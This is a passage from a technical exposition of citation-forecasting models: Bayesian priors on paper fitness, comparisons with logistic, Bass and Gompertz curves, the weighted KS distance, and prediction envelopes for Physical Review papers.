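X can be written as the sum of two parts. The first, mF(T), comes from the head start of m citations that every paper gets. The second adds, for each real citation, the share of the ageing curve that has passed since it arrived. X therefore measures how much opportunity the paper has had to attract citations, given its age and the citations it already had.

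The best λ for a given ageing curve takes one step of calculus. The logarithm of L contains λ only in n ln λ − λX. Its slope is n/λ − X, which is zero when

λ = n/X

So λ is the number of citations received per unit of opportunity. μ and σ have no such formula, so a computer has to search for their values.

The trade-off between parameters remains. For a paper with 52 citations in five years, arriving as on the first curve in the table, the first ageing curve (μ = 1.6, σ = 1.0) gives an X of about 26 and a λ of 2.0. The second (μ = 2.75, σ = 1.365) gives an X of about 10.8 and a λ of 4.8. The formula gives an exact λ for each ageing curve, but it doesn't determine which curve is right.

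The forecast for a later time t starts from the observed count:

c(t) = (m + n) exp(λ[F(t) − F(T)]) − m

Wang et al.'s 2013 formula starts from zero at publication, so its curve may pass above or below the actual count at the end of the training period. The forecast here always passes through that count. If a paper with the first curve's parameters had 60 citations at age five, the 2013 formula would still give 176 at age thirty, whereas this forecast would give 196. Starting from the actual count seems better, because there is no reason to use one already known to be wrong. Shen and colleagues otherwise regard the two models as equivalent when the process uses a lognormal ageing curve.

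### A prior on relative fitness

Maximum likelihood gives some absurd results when a paper has few citations. A paper with none gets λ = 0, so the model predicts that nobody will ever cite it. Now suppose a paper has ten citations and its best-fitting ageing curve has barely begun, so that X is only 0.5. Then λ is 20, and if another 0.8 of the ageing curve passes by age thirty, the forecast is about 355 million citations.

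Shen and colleagues deal with this by adding a prior, which is a distribution of plausible values of λ before anyone looks at the paper's own citations. They use a gamma distribution, which covers positive numbers and has two parameters, α and β. Its mean is α/β and its variance is α/β². They chose it because it has the same mathematical form as the likelihood, so combining the two gives another gamma distribution, with α + n in place of α and β + X in place of β. The mean of this new distribution, called the posterior, is

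λ = (α + n)/(β + X)

The prior therefore works like α extra citations received over β extra units of opportunity. For *Physical Review* papers from the 1960s, the published version of Shen and colleagues' paper gives α = 5.322 and β = 6.796, for an average λ of 0.78. In the example with ten citations, this prior lowers λ from 20 to 2.1 and the forecast from 355 million citations to about 207. The prior matters less for a paper with a long citation record, because its n and X are larger.

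Shen and colleagues choose the α and β that maximize the combined likelihood of the training histories of all the papers in the sample. This requires no citations from after the training period. In effect, the other papers provide information that a single short history lacks.

The prior also almost entirely determines the choice between the two ageing curves. For the paper with 52 citations, it lowers λ from 2.0 to 1.7 with the first curve, and the forecast for age thirty falls from 176 to about 155. With the second curve, λ falls from 4.8 to 3.3 and the forecast from about 820 to about 380. More importantly, a λ near 5 is so improbable under this prior that the first curve goes from about as likely as the second to more than 10,000 times as likely.

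Pulling extreme estimates back usually improves them and removes many false alarms, since few papers have a λ of 5. But it also means that exceptional papers take longer to detect. The most-cited *Physical Review* paper had 3,227 citations in Redner's data, which requires a λ of at least 4.7 when m is 30. The prior for the 1960s gives such a value a probability of less than one in a hundred million.

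#### When the average forecast is finite

Instead of putting a single λ into the forecast, Shen and colleagues average the forecast over the whole posterior distribution. Write Y for F(t) − F(T), the share of the ageing curve that passes between the end of training and the horizon. The average forecast is

(m + n) × [(β + X)/(β + X − Y)]^(α + n) − m

This is valid only if β + X is greater than Y. The forecast grows with λ like exp(λY), while the posterior probability of large λ falls roughly like exp(−(β + X)λ). If β + X is at most Y, very large values of λ make the average infinite. The variance depends on the square of the forecast, which grows like exp(2λY), so it is finite only if β + X is greater than 2Y.

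Y is a share of the ageing curve, so it can never be more than 1, and any β of 2 or more guarantees that both are finite. Every β that Shen and colleagues report is above 4. With β = 0, the example with ten citations would fail the test, since X is 0.5 and Y is 0.8. Too large a β is also a problem, because as β grows without limit while α stays fixed, λ shrinks to zero and the model turns into the no-change forecast.

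A finite variance can still understate the uncertainty in a forecast. For the paper with 52 citations and the first ageing curve, the formula gives a standard deviation of about 20 citations at age thirty, but this covers only the uncertainty about λ. Even if λ were known exactly, the random arrival of citations would produce a standard deviation of about 15, and the ageing curve is uncertain too.

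### Experiments on *Physical Review* papers

Shen and colleagues tested the model on three samples of papers with more than ten citations in their first five years, using a ten-year training period for each sample. The forecasts for the third sample stop at age twenty because the data end in 2009.

| Sample | Papers | Ages forecast | Average λ in the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Physical Review*, 1960s | 3,242 | 11 to 30 | 0.78 |
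| *Physical Review Letters*, 1970s | 2,017 | 11 to 30 | 0.72 |
| *Physical Review B*, 1980s | 3,732 | 11 to 20 | 0.86 |

They compared the model with the prior, the model without it, and two regressions. The first regression, autoregression, predicts a count as a linear function of earlier counts. The second predicts the logarithm of the later count from the logarithm of the early one.

The first measure was the mean absolute percentage error, which averages the size of the percentage errors over all papers. A forecast of 110 for a paper that gets 100 citations has an error of 10%. The second measure was accuracy, the share of papers whose forecast was within 10% of the actual count.

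The model with the prior did best on all three samples, and its lead over the regressions grew with the length of the forecast. For the 1960s papers, its average error over the first ten years after training was 7.8%. Shen and colleagues plot accuracy as curves but don't give the percentages. If anything, the comparison favored the regressions, because they used the later citations of all the other papers in the sample to forecast each one. A real forecaster would not have that data, and the model used only the ten training years.

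Without the prior, the model was still more accurate than the regressions, but its average percentage error was unimpressive. Shen and colleagues explain that it did well on most papers and very badly on "a handful". These failures barely affect accuracy, since a forecast off by 20% and one off by a factor of a thousand each count as one miss, but a single paper can ruin the average error. A few very large errors are what one would expect if overfitting gives a few papers a very high λ, and they are the best evidence in the paper that the prior is worth having.

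The counts include the citations from the ten training years, which makes an error of 7.8% less impressive. If a paper has 40 citations at age ten and 44 at age twenty, a forecast of no further citations is wrong by only 9%. Penner and colleagues make a similar point about correlation. Under their assumptions, totals at ages ten and twenty have a correlation of √(10/20), or 0.71, even if the citations in the second decade are unrelated to those in the first. Shen and colleagues did not compare their model with a no-change forecast, so these results can't show how much the model improves on one.

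They also found that the model with the prior reproduced the overall distribution of citation counts in each sample. Matching the distribution is a weaker test than forecasting individual papers' citations, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

Longer training periods reduced the error for the 1960s papers, although the gains soon became small. The average λ in the prior barely changed when training increased from five to fifteen years, so even short histories seem to be enough to estimate the typical λ of a large group of papers. Estimating λ for a single paper is harder.

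Results for the review journal *Reviews of Modern Physics* varied by decade. These errors are also averages over the first ten years after training.

| Papers published in | Average λ in the prior | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 1.04 | 7.5% |
| 1960s | 1.07 | 8.4% |
| 1970s | 1.25 | 11.1% |
| 1980s | 1.99 | 12.0% |

Shen and colleagues attribute the rising error to growing inequality in citations. The rise in λ may also contribute, since the same percentage error in λ causes a larger forecast error when λ is large. The model did worse for the journal's more recent papers, which were also the ones it predicted would be cited most.

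## Logistic, Bass and Gompertz curves, and the test of fit

Shen and colleagues compared the growth-and-decay model with regressions. Wang et al. had already compared it with three older curves, the logistic (from population studies), the Bass (from marketing) and the Gompertz (from life insurance). All three are S-shaped, rising slowly, then quickly, then leveling off.

### The three curves

The first version of the 2013 paper lists the curves with their formulas. Here c∞ is the final total, and the Gompertz rate is written g to distinguish it from q in the Bass curve.

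| Curve | New citations per year | Cumulative citations, c(t) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | r c (1 − c/c∞) | c∞ / [1 + exp(−r(t − τ))] |
| Bass | (p + q c/c∞)(c∞ − c) | c∞ [1 − exp(−(p + q)t)] / [1 + (q/p) exp(−(p + q)t)] |
| Gompertz | g c ln(c∞/c) | c∞ exp(−exp(−(a + gt))) |

Pierre-François Verhulst devised the logistic curve in 1838, and Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed popularized it in 1920 with a study of the US population. *Exploring the Dynamics of Journal Citations* (Mingers, 2005) explains that a population at first grows in proportion to its size, then grows more slowly as it fills its environment. When the curve is applied to citations, a paper's citation rate rises with the number of citations it already has and falls as that number nears its final total. The rate peaks at age τ, when half of the citations have arrived, and its decline mirrors its rise.

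A logistic curve cannot start at zero because its rate is proportional to c alone, the same flaw that Guo and Suo found in the 2013 model's stated rate. A fitted curve therefore has to start with a few citations on the day the paper appears. The Gompertz curve has the same problem.

Frank Bass published his curve in 1969 to describe sales of new consumer durables. Some people buy on their own initiative, at a rate p, and others buy because earlier buyers influenced them, at a rate that depends on q. For citations, c∞ is the number of papers that will ever cite the article, and each of them that has not yet cited it has a chance of p + q c/c∞ per year of doing so. The p term lets a paper gain its first citation, as the constant m does in the Wang–Song–Barabási model. *Modeling the diffusion of scientific publications* (Fok and Franses, 2006) gives the time of the peak as ln(q/p)/(p + q) years,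 when at most half of the citations have arrived.

In 1825, Benjamin Gompertz proposed that human death rates rise exponentially with age, as part of his work on valuing life annuities. Forecasters later turned his formula into a growth curve. Its growth rate peaks when the cumulative count reaches c∞/e, or about 37% of the eventual total, so the rate declines more slowly than it rises.

In the logistic, Bass and Gompertz curves, citations slow down because a paper runs out of potential citers, whereas in the 2013 Wang–Song–Barabási model they slow down because the paper ages. The models therefore treat an unexpected citation to a paper past its peak differently. On a Bass or logistic curve with a fixed total, it lowers the later citation rate because one fewer potential citer remains. In the Wang–Song–Barabási model, it raises the later rate because the paper has become more visible. A fixed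 pool makes less sense for citations than for households that each need one video recorder, since new papers that could cite an old one appear every year.

### Earlier uses for citations

Ten years before the 2013 model, Franses (2003) fitted the Bass curve to citations of articles published in 1987 in *Econometrica*, a leading economics journal (*On the diffusion of scientific publications; The case of Econometrica 1987*). Citations peaked after 6.5 years on average, and after 14 years the articles had nearly reached their estimated total citations.

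Fok and Franses extended this to 411 articles from *Econometrica* and 116 from the *Journal of Econometrics*, each with at least ten citations. They examined whether features such as the number of authors, pages or references explain an article's final total and the timing of its peak. They found that articles with more references receive more citations. They estimated all the articles in a journal together, which stabilises the results for each one, much as Shen and colleagues' prior does. They left out articles published after 1995 because estimates of a Bass curve are very inaccurate when the data stop before the peak.

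Min, Ding and colleagues, in *Innovation or Imitation*, applied the Bass curve to a much larger collection, the papers of 629 Nobel Prize winners. Of the 28,769 papers with at least twenty citations, 18.67% could not be fitted. For those with usable estimates, the median p was 0.032 and the median q was 0.216. Citations to a paper with both values would peak at 7.7 years.

Min and colleagues interpreted p and q by looking at the citation histories that went with different values, and were careful not to read them as innovation and imitation. A large p meant a large share of the citations came early, and a large q meant a sharp peak followed by a quick decline. Most of the 150 papers with very low values of both had yearly citations that kept rising, and the median citation count for all 150 was 647. So the two parameters are useful for describing the shape of a citation history, even if nobody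 can say which citations were imitations.

The fits were mediocre, with a median R² (the share of variation a curve accounts for) of 0.50. The largest estimated final total was 230,283 citations, so the Bass curve evidently produces runaway estimates, as the Wang–Song–Barabási model does. Min and colleagues conclude that the Bass curve describes citations better than it predicts them. They found that, when fitted to ten years of data, it tends to underestimate a paper's citation count at age twenty.

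Mingers tested the logistic and Gompertz curves on fourteen years of citations to more than 600 papers that six management science journals published in 1990. He also tested the Weibull and gamma curves, which are more flexible and come from the study of equipment failures and waiting times. All four curves have three parameters. He fitted each to the papers' combined cumulative citations, which reached 8,573 after fourteen years.

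| Curve | Sum of squared errors | Estimated final total |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 880,016 | 8,918 |
| Gompertz | 191,804 | 10,600 |
| Weibull | 39,265 | 11,999 |
| Gamma | 28,649 | 14,040 |

The logistic forecast is implausible because it leaves only 345 citations for the whole future of papers that had received 635 in the fourteenth year alone. Mingers nevertheless thought all four curves appeared to fit reasonably well on a graph of cumulative counts. The differences became obvious only when he plotted yearly citations.

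The results for individual papers were less clear-cut. Only 36 papers had at least fifteen citations and had almost stopped receiving new ones. The logistic curve fitted best for six of them, the Gompertz for eight, and the gamma or Weibull for the other 22. Citations to these papers tailed off early, so curves that decline fast are more likely to fit them. In nine of the papers, citations dipped markedly after eight or nine years and then recovered, which none of the four curves can reproduce.

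### How fast late citations fall

Wang et al. (2013) attribute the weakness of the three rival models to the shapes of their curves. The logistic curve is symmetric, unlike real citation histories. The Bass and Gompertz curves are asymmetric, but according to the paper they fall much faster than real citations do, with "exponential" decay for the Bass and "double-exponential" decay for the Gompertz.

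The late rates follow from the formulas in the table. When c is close to c∞:

- The logistic rate, r c (1 − c/c∞), is about r(c∞ − c), and the remaining citations c∞ − c shrink like exp(−rt). Yearly citations therefore fall like exp(−rt) too.
- The Bass rate is about (p + q)(c∞ − c), so yearly citations fall like exp(−(p + q)t).
- For the Gompertz curve, ln(c∞/c) equals exp(−(a + gt)) at every age. The yearly rate is exactly g c exp(−(a + gt)), and since c hardly changes any more, it falls like exp(−gt).

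All three curves have plain exponential tails. "Double-exponential" describes the formula for the Gompertz curve's cumulative count, which has one exponential inside another, but late in a paper's life the outer one is almost equal to 1, leaving a single exponential in the tail. The term does fit the tail in Gompertz's original law of mortality, where the number of survivors falls double-exponentially at high ages. Mingers correctly approximates late growth on the Gompertz growth curve as proportional to the remaining distance to the curve's upper limit.

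The mistake matters because it suggests that the Gompertz curve declines fastest of the three, when it often declines slowest. In Mingers's fits to all six journals, late citations fall by 18% a year on the Gompertz curve and 32% a year on the logistic.

Late in the Wang–Song–Barabási model, yearly citations follow the ageing curve P(t). Taking the logarithm of P(t) and differentiating gives its proportional rate of decline:

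[1 + (ln t − μ)/σ²] / t

An exponential falls by the same percentage every year. Here the percentage shrinks as the paper gets older, because the age t in the denominator grows faster than the logarithm in the numerator. At age exp(μ) the expression equals 1/t, which is the rate of decline when citations fall in inverse proportion to age, as Redner found for older *Physical Review* papers taken together. In the full model, which includes preferential attachment, yearly citations in the worked example with λ = 2.87 fall by about 8% a year at age twenty, 7% at thirty and 4% at sixty.

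The effect on a forecast is easiest to see when all four curves are drawn through the same points. The logistic, Bass and Gompertz curves below pass through the worked example's citation counts at ages two, six and ten.

| Curve | Age 2 | Age 4 | Age 6 | Age 8 | Age 10 | Age 30 | Citations per year at age 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang–Song–Barabási | 33 | 85 | 139 | 188 | 231 | 422 | 8.5 |
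| Gompertz | 33 | 81 | 139 | 191 | 231 | 302 | 1.5 |
| Bass | 33 | 81 | 139 | 192 | 231 | 279 | 0.5 |
| Logistic | 33 | 75 | 139 | 197 | 231 | 254 | under 0.1 |

In the first ten years, the Gompertz and Bass curves stay within nine citations of the curve from the Wang–Song–Barabási model. Over the next twenty years, the paper gains 191 citations in that model, 71 on the Gompertz curve, 48 on the Bass and 23 on the logistic. The example assumes that the paper follows the Wang–Song–Barabási model, so it isn't evidence for it. But it does explain why Wang et al. found that the other three models underestimated late citations, with more than half of the papers ending over two standard deviations above the forecast.

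But the exponential tail cannot be the whole explanation. The gamma curve has an exponential tail too, and the Weibull curve, with the parameter values Mingers estimated, eventually falls even faster than an exponential, yet both fitted his data far better than the logistic or the Gompertz. Della Briotta Parolo and colleagues also found that an exponential usually described the average decline in citations better than a power law did.

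A more likely explanation is that the logistic and Gompertz curves each have a single parameter, r and g respectively, that controls how steeply the curve both rises and falls. A curve that rises steeply in the first few years must therefore also fall steeply afterwards, but papers typically gain attention within a few years and lose it over decades. The gamma curve can follow this pattern because it has one parameter for the shape of the rise and another for the length of the decline.

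The Bass curve has a little more freedom, since p and q can vary separately. In the worked example, citations peak when the paper has about 18% of its final 499. A Bass curve with p = 0.042 and q = 0.065 peaks at the same age and the same share, but its citation rate starts at 21 a year on the day of publication and peaks at 22, so it hardly rises.

### A lognormal curve without preferential attachment

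A referee suggested a fourth rival to Wang et al.: their own model with preferential attachment taken out. The rate is then λmP(t), with no c in it, and the cumulative count is

c(t) = mλΦ((ln t − μ)/σ)

It has the same three parameters and the same slow decline, so it tests whether the formula needs past citations.

For small λ the two models nearly coincide. Expanding the exponential in the 2013 formula as a series gives m[λΦ + (λΦ)²/2 + (λΦ)³/6 + …]. The first term is the lognormal model, and the remaining terms are what preferential attachment adds. Wang et al. look for the λ at which this addition becomes noticeable, and print the condition as

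(λΦ)²/2! + (λΦ)³/3! + … < 1

They say that this gives λ < 0.25, or an ultimate impact below 8.5 citations, but the inequality as printed gives a much higher threshold. With Φ = 1, its left-hand side is exp(λ) − 1 − λ, which stays below 1 until λ reaches about 1.15, or 64 citations. The stated threshold follows only if the left-hand side is multiplied by m = 30. The condition then becomes "the two models differ by less than one citation", which is sensible and clearly what they intended. The factor m is missing from the printed inequality, as it is from the model's stated rate. Wang et al. note that the threshold of 8.5 citations is close to an earlier empirical finding that the effect of preferential attachment is hidden in papers with fewer than seven citations.

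They report that above the threshold, the lognormal model fails to predict the citations of papers with medium and high counts. However, the threshold comes from comparing the two models with the same λ, μ and σ. Anyone fitting the lognormal model would estimate its parameters separately, and the two models are then very hard to tell apart. For a paper with λ = 1, a lognormal curve with the same total of 51.5, a slightly larger μ and a slightly smaller σ stays within half a citation of the 2013 model at every age.

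A lognormal curve can also closely match the 2013 model for the much more highly cited paper in the worked example. With time in years, a lognormal curve with a total of 499 citations, μ = 2.38 and σ = 1.05 stays within about six citations of the model for the first thirty years, by which time the paper has 422 citations. Random variation in when citations arrive would hide a difference of that size.

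So a good fit to one paper's complete history is almost no evidence of whether preferential attachment affects its citations. That evidence has to come from comparing papers, as Wang et al. did when they grouped them by their earlier citations. The reported failure of the lognormal model is easier to understand if it concerns forecasts from short histories, or a comparison that kept μ and σ fixed. The parameters also depend on the model. The paper's impact time, exp(μ), is 4.4 years in one model and 10.8 years in the other, although the curves are practically the same.

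*Scientometric engineering* (2021) also used a lognormal "jump-decay" component but added a different second component to it. It fitted this model to the citations of papers on the preprint server arXiv and calculated each component's share of the total. In computer science and high-energy physics, the average citation curves have a sharp bend soon after posting that a single lognormal lacks.

### The weighted KS distance

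To compare the fits, Wang et al. used a weighted version of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov, or KS, distance. The ordinary KS distance is the largest vertical gap between two cumulative curves. The weighted version divides each gap by a scale that depends on how far the paper has got through its history, then takes the largest result. Reia and Fontanari write it as

w = max over t of |c(t) − ĉ(t)| / √([1 + c(t)][c(T) − c(t) + 1])

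where c(t) is the actual count, ĉ(t) is the fitted count and T is the end of the history. The scale is largest when half of the citations have arrived and smallest at the two ends. A gap of two citations therefore counts for more at the start or the end, where the actual and fitted counts ought to be close, than in the middle.

Suppose the 2002 paper from the first section, which had 25 citations by 2008, is fitted with a logistic curve (c∞ = 26, r = 1, τ = 2.6) and a Gompertz curve (c∞ = 27, a = −1.44, g = 0.66), with 2002 as year zero.

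| Year | Actual count | Scale | Logistic count | Logistic gap ÷ scale | Gompertz count | Gompertz gap ÷ scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 0 | 5.1 | 1.8 | 0.35 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| 2003 | 3 | 9.6 | 4.4 | 0.14 | 3.0 | 0.00 |
| 2004 | 9 | 13.0 | 9.2 | 0.02 | 8.7 | 0.02 |
| 2005 | 16 | 13.0 | 15.6 | 0.03 | 15.1 | 0.07 |
| 2006 | 20 | 11.2 | 20.9 | 0.08 | 20.0 | 0.00 |
| 2007 | 23 | 8.5 | 23.8 | 0.10 | 23.1 | 0.01 |
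| 2008 | 25 | 5.1 | 25.2 | 0.03 | 24.9 | 0.02 |

The weighted KS distance is 0.35 for the logistic curve and 0.08 for the Gompertz. The Gompertz curve's largest raw gap is in 2005, when it is 0.9 citations too low, but the weighting makes the gap of 0.4 in 2002 count slightly more. The logistic curve's distance is large almost entirely because the curve cannot start at zero. From 2004 onward it is within one citation of the actual count every year.

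This sensitivity to the ends grows with the number of citations. The logistic curve drawn through the worked example's first ten years starts at 12 citations instead of none. That gap gives a distance of 0.8 over those ten years, more than any later gap does. Reia and Fontanari's formula includes the date of publication in the maximum, so it heavily penalises the logistic and Gompertz curves for a starting error that has little bearing on forecasts at age thirty. A least-squares fit does not give the ends extra weight, so it does not specifically reduce this penalty.

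In the 2013 comparison, the Wang–Song–Barabási model fit the citation histories of the 4,492 well-cited *Physical Review* papers from the 1960s better than the logistic, Bass and Gompertz curves did, with the lowest distances for most of the papers.

Reia and Fontanari later repeated the test with fifty years of citations for 4,669 physics papers published from 1960 to 1968. They compared the Wang–Song–Barabási model with the SIR epidemic model, which treats a citation as an infection that a paper passes on to later papers. They found that the SIR model performs practically the same as the Bass curve. They sorted the papers into four groups by the shape of their citation histories. The Wang–Song–Barabási model fitted three of the groups only marginally better than the SIR model did. Both models fitted the fourth group very poorly, which consisted of 374 papers whose citations came unusually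 late. On this evidence, the Wang–Song–Barabási model has a small advantage over a Bass-type curve when both are fitted to the whole citation history.

### Why the distance is not a significance test

Wang et al. call their method a weighted KS "test". The classical KS test gives the probability that independent observations drawn from a particular curve would show a gap at least as large as the one observed. The distances here can't be used to calculate such a probability.

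One reason is that the same citations are used both to fit the curve and to test it. Standard tables for the KS test assume that the curve was fixed before the data were seen, so a test based on them would accept fitted curves too easily. If the 25 citations in the example were independent draws from a curve fixed in advance, a typical gap at any one date would be about 1/√25, or 0.2, on the weighted scale, and the largest gap would usually be bigger. The Gompertz curve's distance of only 0.08 would be surprising for such a curve, but not for one with three parameters chosen to follow seven yearly counts.

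Citations also depend on each other. Under preferential attachment, a paper that happens to be cited early tends to attract more citations later. For a paper with λ = 1, the final count has a standard deviation of about 12, compared with 7 if citations were independent events with the same average. Fitting a curve to the paper's own total removes most of this scatter. In Shen and colleagues' version of the model, once the number of citations is known, their dates behave like independent draws. But real citations also cluster for reasons outside the model, as when a research group cites the same paper in three articles in one year. Clusters produce larger gaps between the curve and the data than the standard tables allow for, so a test that ignores them would reject good curves too often.

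These two errors work in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel. A proper test could simulate many histories from a fitted model, including any clustering, then refit the model to each one and count how often the distance is at least as large as the observed one.

The distance is also hard to average over papers, because the part due to chance shrinks as citations grow, from about 0.2 for 25 citations to 0.02 for 2,500. A distance of 0.1 is therefore excellent for a paper with 25 citations but poor for one with 2,500. Comparing different curves on the same paper, which is what matters for the 2013 ranking, avoids this problem.

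### Parameters and flexibility

Adding a parameter to a curve can't make its best fit worse if the fit and the score use the same measure, because the new parameter can take the value that leaves the curve unchanged. The weighted KS distance does not penalise the added flexibility. Reia and Fontanari found that a general time-series method fitted the citation histories they studied perfectly but did not forecast them best.

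Statisticians often correct for extra parameters by subtracting a penalty from the log-likelihood. In large samples, a parameter that fits only noise raises the log-likelihood by about half a unit on average. Akaike's information criterion, the best-known correction, subtracts one unit for each parameter. Applying it to citation curves would mean fitting them by maximum likelihood instead of by least squares on cumulative counts.

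The correction for the number of parameters would not change the ranking in the 2013 comparison, because the Wang–Song–Barabási model and the logistic, Bass and Gompertz curves all have three parameters for each paper. The constant m doesn't count as a fourth because it is the same for all papers.

Curves with the same number of parameters can differ greatly in flexibility. Mingers's four curves all have three parameters, but their squared errors differed by a factor of thirty. The Wang–Song–Barabási model also had an advantage that a parameter count doesn't capture. Wang et al. chose its lognormal ageing curve after examining *Physical Review* citations, then compared the fits on papers from the same collection. They took the rival curves unchanged from other subjects. A fairer comparison would have adapted each rival to the data too, for example by giving the Bass curve a slower decline.

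Flexible curves help when a paper's citation history is complete but can mislead when it is short. Mingers gives the example of a management paper that was still being cited after fourteen years. All four curves seemed to fit its cumulative citations well, but they predicted final totals of 73 (logistic), 168 (Gompertz), 4,500 (gamma) and 6,800 (Weibull). The gamma and Weibull curves had done best on the journals' combined citations, yet they gave absurd totals for this paper, which received one citation the following year.

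He also measured how much the fits worsened with less data, using the 36 papers that had almost stopped receiving citations. When he fitted the curves to only the first five years, the squared error over all fourteen years was on average 29 times as large as when he fitted all fourteen. This was even though he picked the best of the four curves each time, which a forecaster could not have done. On average, the error took until about year nine to fall to twice its final value. The curve that fitted best after five years was still the best after fourteen for only a third of the papers.

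## How the envelope is built and how many papers stay inside it

A curve fitted to five years of a paper's citations predicts a single count for age thirty, without showing how uncertain that prediction is. Wang et al. therefore give each forecast a prediction envelope, a range around it in which they expect the later count to fall. They borrowed the idea from weather prediction and data mining. Wang and Barabási compare the envelope to a hurricane forecast, which shows the storm's most likely track inside a cone of other possible tracks.

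The 2013 article only outlines the envelope and gives the calculation in its supplement, but Shen and colleagues published a version of the model with enough of the mathematics to build an envelope step by step.

### From uncertain parameters to a range of counts

1. Take many combinations of λ, μ and σ. Weight each by how probable it makes the citation dates in the training period and, if there is a prior, by how plausible the prior makes it.
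2. For each combination, work out the probability of every possible count at age thirty, allowing for chance in when citations arrive.
3. Average these probabilities, using the weights. This gives a single distribution for the count at age thirty.
4. Summarize the distribution by its most likely count and its standard deviation.

The paper used earlier to illustrate the trade-off between parameters had 52 citations after five years. Suppose for now that its ageing curve is known (μ = 1.6 and σ = 1.0, with time in years) and that λ is 1.75, about what the prior gives.

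The model treats this paper as if it had 82 citations, because it adds the head start of 30. Each of the 82 attracts new citations, which then attract more, so the total consists of 82 separately growing families. On average, each family grows by a factor of G = exp(λY), where Y is the share of the ageing curve that passes between ages five and thirty. Here Y is 0.46 and G is about 2.24. A family that starts with one citation ends with G on average, with a variance of G(G − 1). For all 82 families together:

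- Average number of new citations = 82(G − 1) ≈ 101
- Variance = 82G(G − 1) ≈ 227, a standard deviation of about 15

Without preferential attachment, the 101 new citations would arrive independently and the standard deviation would be only about 10.

The uncertainty about λ adds a standard deviation of about 20, according to the formula from Shen and colleagues. Adding the variances of the two sources gives a total standard deviation of √(15² + 20²), or 25. The table repeats the calculation for ten years of training, assuming the paper has by then reached the 107 citations its curve predicts.

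| | Five years of training | Ten years of training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations so far | 52 | 107 |
| Average forecast for age thirty | 154 | 171 |
| Most likely count at age thirty | 147 | 169 |
| Standard deviation due to λ | 20 | 7 |
| Standard deviation due to chance arrivals | 15 | 10 |
| Combined standard deviation | 25 | 12 |
| Most likely count ± 1 standard deviation | 122 to 172 | 157 to 181 |
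| Most likely count ± 2 standard deviations | 97 to 197 | 145 to 193 |

The most likely count is below the average because the distribution has a longer tail on the high side. Five more years of data halve the width of the envelope, mostly by reducing the uncertainty about λ. The chance arrival of citations then becomes the larger source of uncertainty, and better parameter estimates cannot remove it.

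Both the 2013 article and the 2021 book attribute the envelope to uncertainty in the parameters, and neither mentions chance arrivals of citations after the training period. If the envelope left these out, the stated standard deviation in the five-year example would be 20 when the true one is 25, and about 11% of outcomes would fall more than two stated standard deviations from the forecast, instead of the usual 5% or so.

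#### When the ageing curve is unknown

The ageing curve is usually uncertain too, which can make the envelope far wider. Without the prior, a second, later ageing curve fits this paper's data almost as well as the first and gives about 820 citations at age thirty instead of 176. If the forecaster gives the first curve a 60% chance and the second 40%, uncertainty about which is right contributes a standard deviation of about 315 citations by itself.

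The most likely count is still close to 176, because the first curve's possible counts are close together and the second curve's are spread out. But the distribution has two separate humps, which a symmetric range summarizes poorly. An envelope of two standard deviations now reaches above 800 and below zero, although the paper already has 52 citations and cannot lose them.

### The score z30

To judge a forecast against the outcome, Wang et al. use the score z30, which is the number of standard deviations between the actual count at age thirty and the most likely one:

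z30 = |actual count − most likely count| / standard deviation

If the paper in the table reaches 176 citations at age thirty, its score is (176 − 147)/25, or about 1.2, after five years of training and (176 − 169)/12, or about 0.6, after ten.

Dividing the error by the standard deviation puts papers with very different citation counts on one scale. An error of 30 citations is serious for a forecast of 40 but trivial for a forecast of 2,000. This division also means that a low score can come from either an accurate forecast or a very uncertain one.

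### The result for 4,492 papers

Wang et al. calculated z30 for *Physical Review* papers from the 1960s. The article's text refers to all such papers, but the graph's caption limits the sample to the 4,492 that had at least ten citations within five years. Of these, 93.5% had a z30 of at most 2, and the other 6.5%, about 292 papers, fell outside the envelope. Wang et al. also report that very large scores were extremely rare.

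The cutoff of ten citations is fair in one respect, because it uses only information available to a forecaster after five years. Choosing papers by their citation counts at age thirty would have given the forecasts an advantage that no real forecaster has.

#### Five years of training or ten

The article's text and caption disagree about how much data the forecasts used. According to the text, the 6.5% figure comes from five years of training, so the model gave the right range "for 93.5% of papers 25 years into the future". According to the caption, the 93.5% belongs to the red curve, which shows ten years of training, while the blue curve shows five. If the caption is right, the forecasts reached only twenty years ahead.

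The contradiction appears in Wang et al.'s first version of June 2013, their final preprint and the published article.

The caption is more likely to be right. It describes each curve separately, so a mix-up there would have involved two curves, not just one number. The text also contrasts the 6.5% with the results of rival models trained on ten years of data, and the comparison is like for like only if the Wang–Song–Barabási model had ten years too. This isn't conclusive, because the text could be comparing results from different training periods.

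If the caption is right, the text gives no coverage figure for five years of training. Coverage need not be lower than 93.5% in that case, because forecasts from five years are less accurate but have wider envelopes, and the two effects would roughly cancel if the envelopes were well calibrated. For a committee considering a five-year-old paper, the main difference would be the wider envelope.

#### One standard deviation or two

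The article illustrates the envelope with three papers. With five years of training data, two stay inside the envelope and the model overestimates the third's citations. Wang and Barabási add that with ten years of training data, the third paper falls well within its envelope, even though the envelope is narrower.

The grey bands in these graphs cover scores up to 1, but 93.5% is the share of papers with scores up to 2, a range twice as wide. Readers who see both will probably mistake 93.5% for the share of papers that stay inside bands like these.

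The article gives no percentage for the narrower band. If the scores followed a bell curve with 6.5% of them above 2, about 64% would be at most 1, and around 1,600 of the 4,492 papers would fall outside the bands as drawn. Two of the three example papers stay inside their bands, which is close to the expected share, but Wang et al. chose one of the three to illustrate a miss, so the examples aren't evidence of coverage.

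Whether a paper counts as inside the envelope can depend on the width chosen. In the table's example, with five years of training, a final count of 176 is outside the one-standard-deviation range of 122 to 172 but inside the two-standard-deviation range of 97 to 197.

### Is 292 too many?

The article gives no expected share of papers with a score of at most 2. In a normal distribution, or bell curve, 95.45% of outcomes fall within two standard deviations of the center. That would leave about 204 of the 4,492 papers outside, 88 fewer than the actual number.

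If the papers were independent, the count would typically differ from the expected 204 by only about 14, so an excess of 88 would be far too large to be chance. It would mean that the envelopes were slightly too narrow, as if the stated standard deviations were about 8% too small.

That conclusion assumes a bell curve, which is doubtful here. Citation counts have a long tail on the high side, and Wang et al. measure the score from the most likely count, which lies below the average. So even perfectly calibrated forecasts can leave more or less than 4.55% of papers outside the envelope.

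The table below shows this for forecasts in which the possible counts follow a lognormal distribution. In these examples, the forecaster knows the distribution exactly, so there is no miscalibration. The left column shows how spread out the possible counts are by comparing the 84th percentile with the median.

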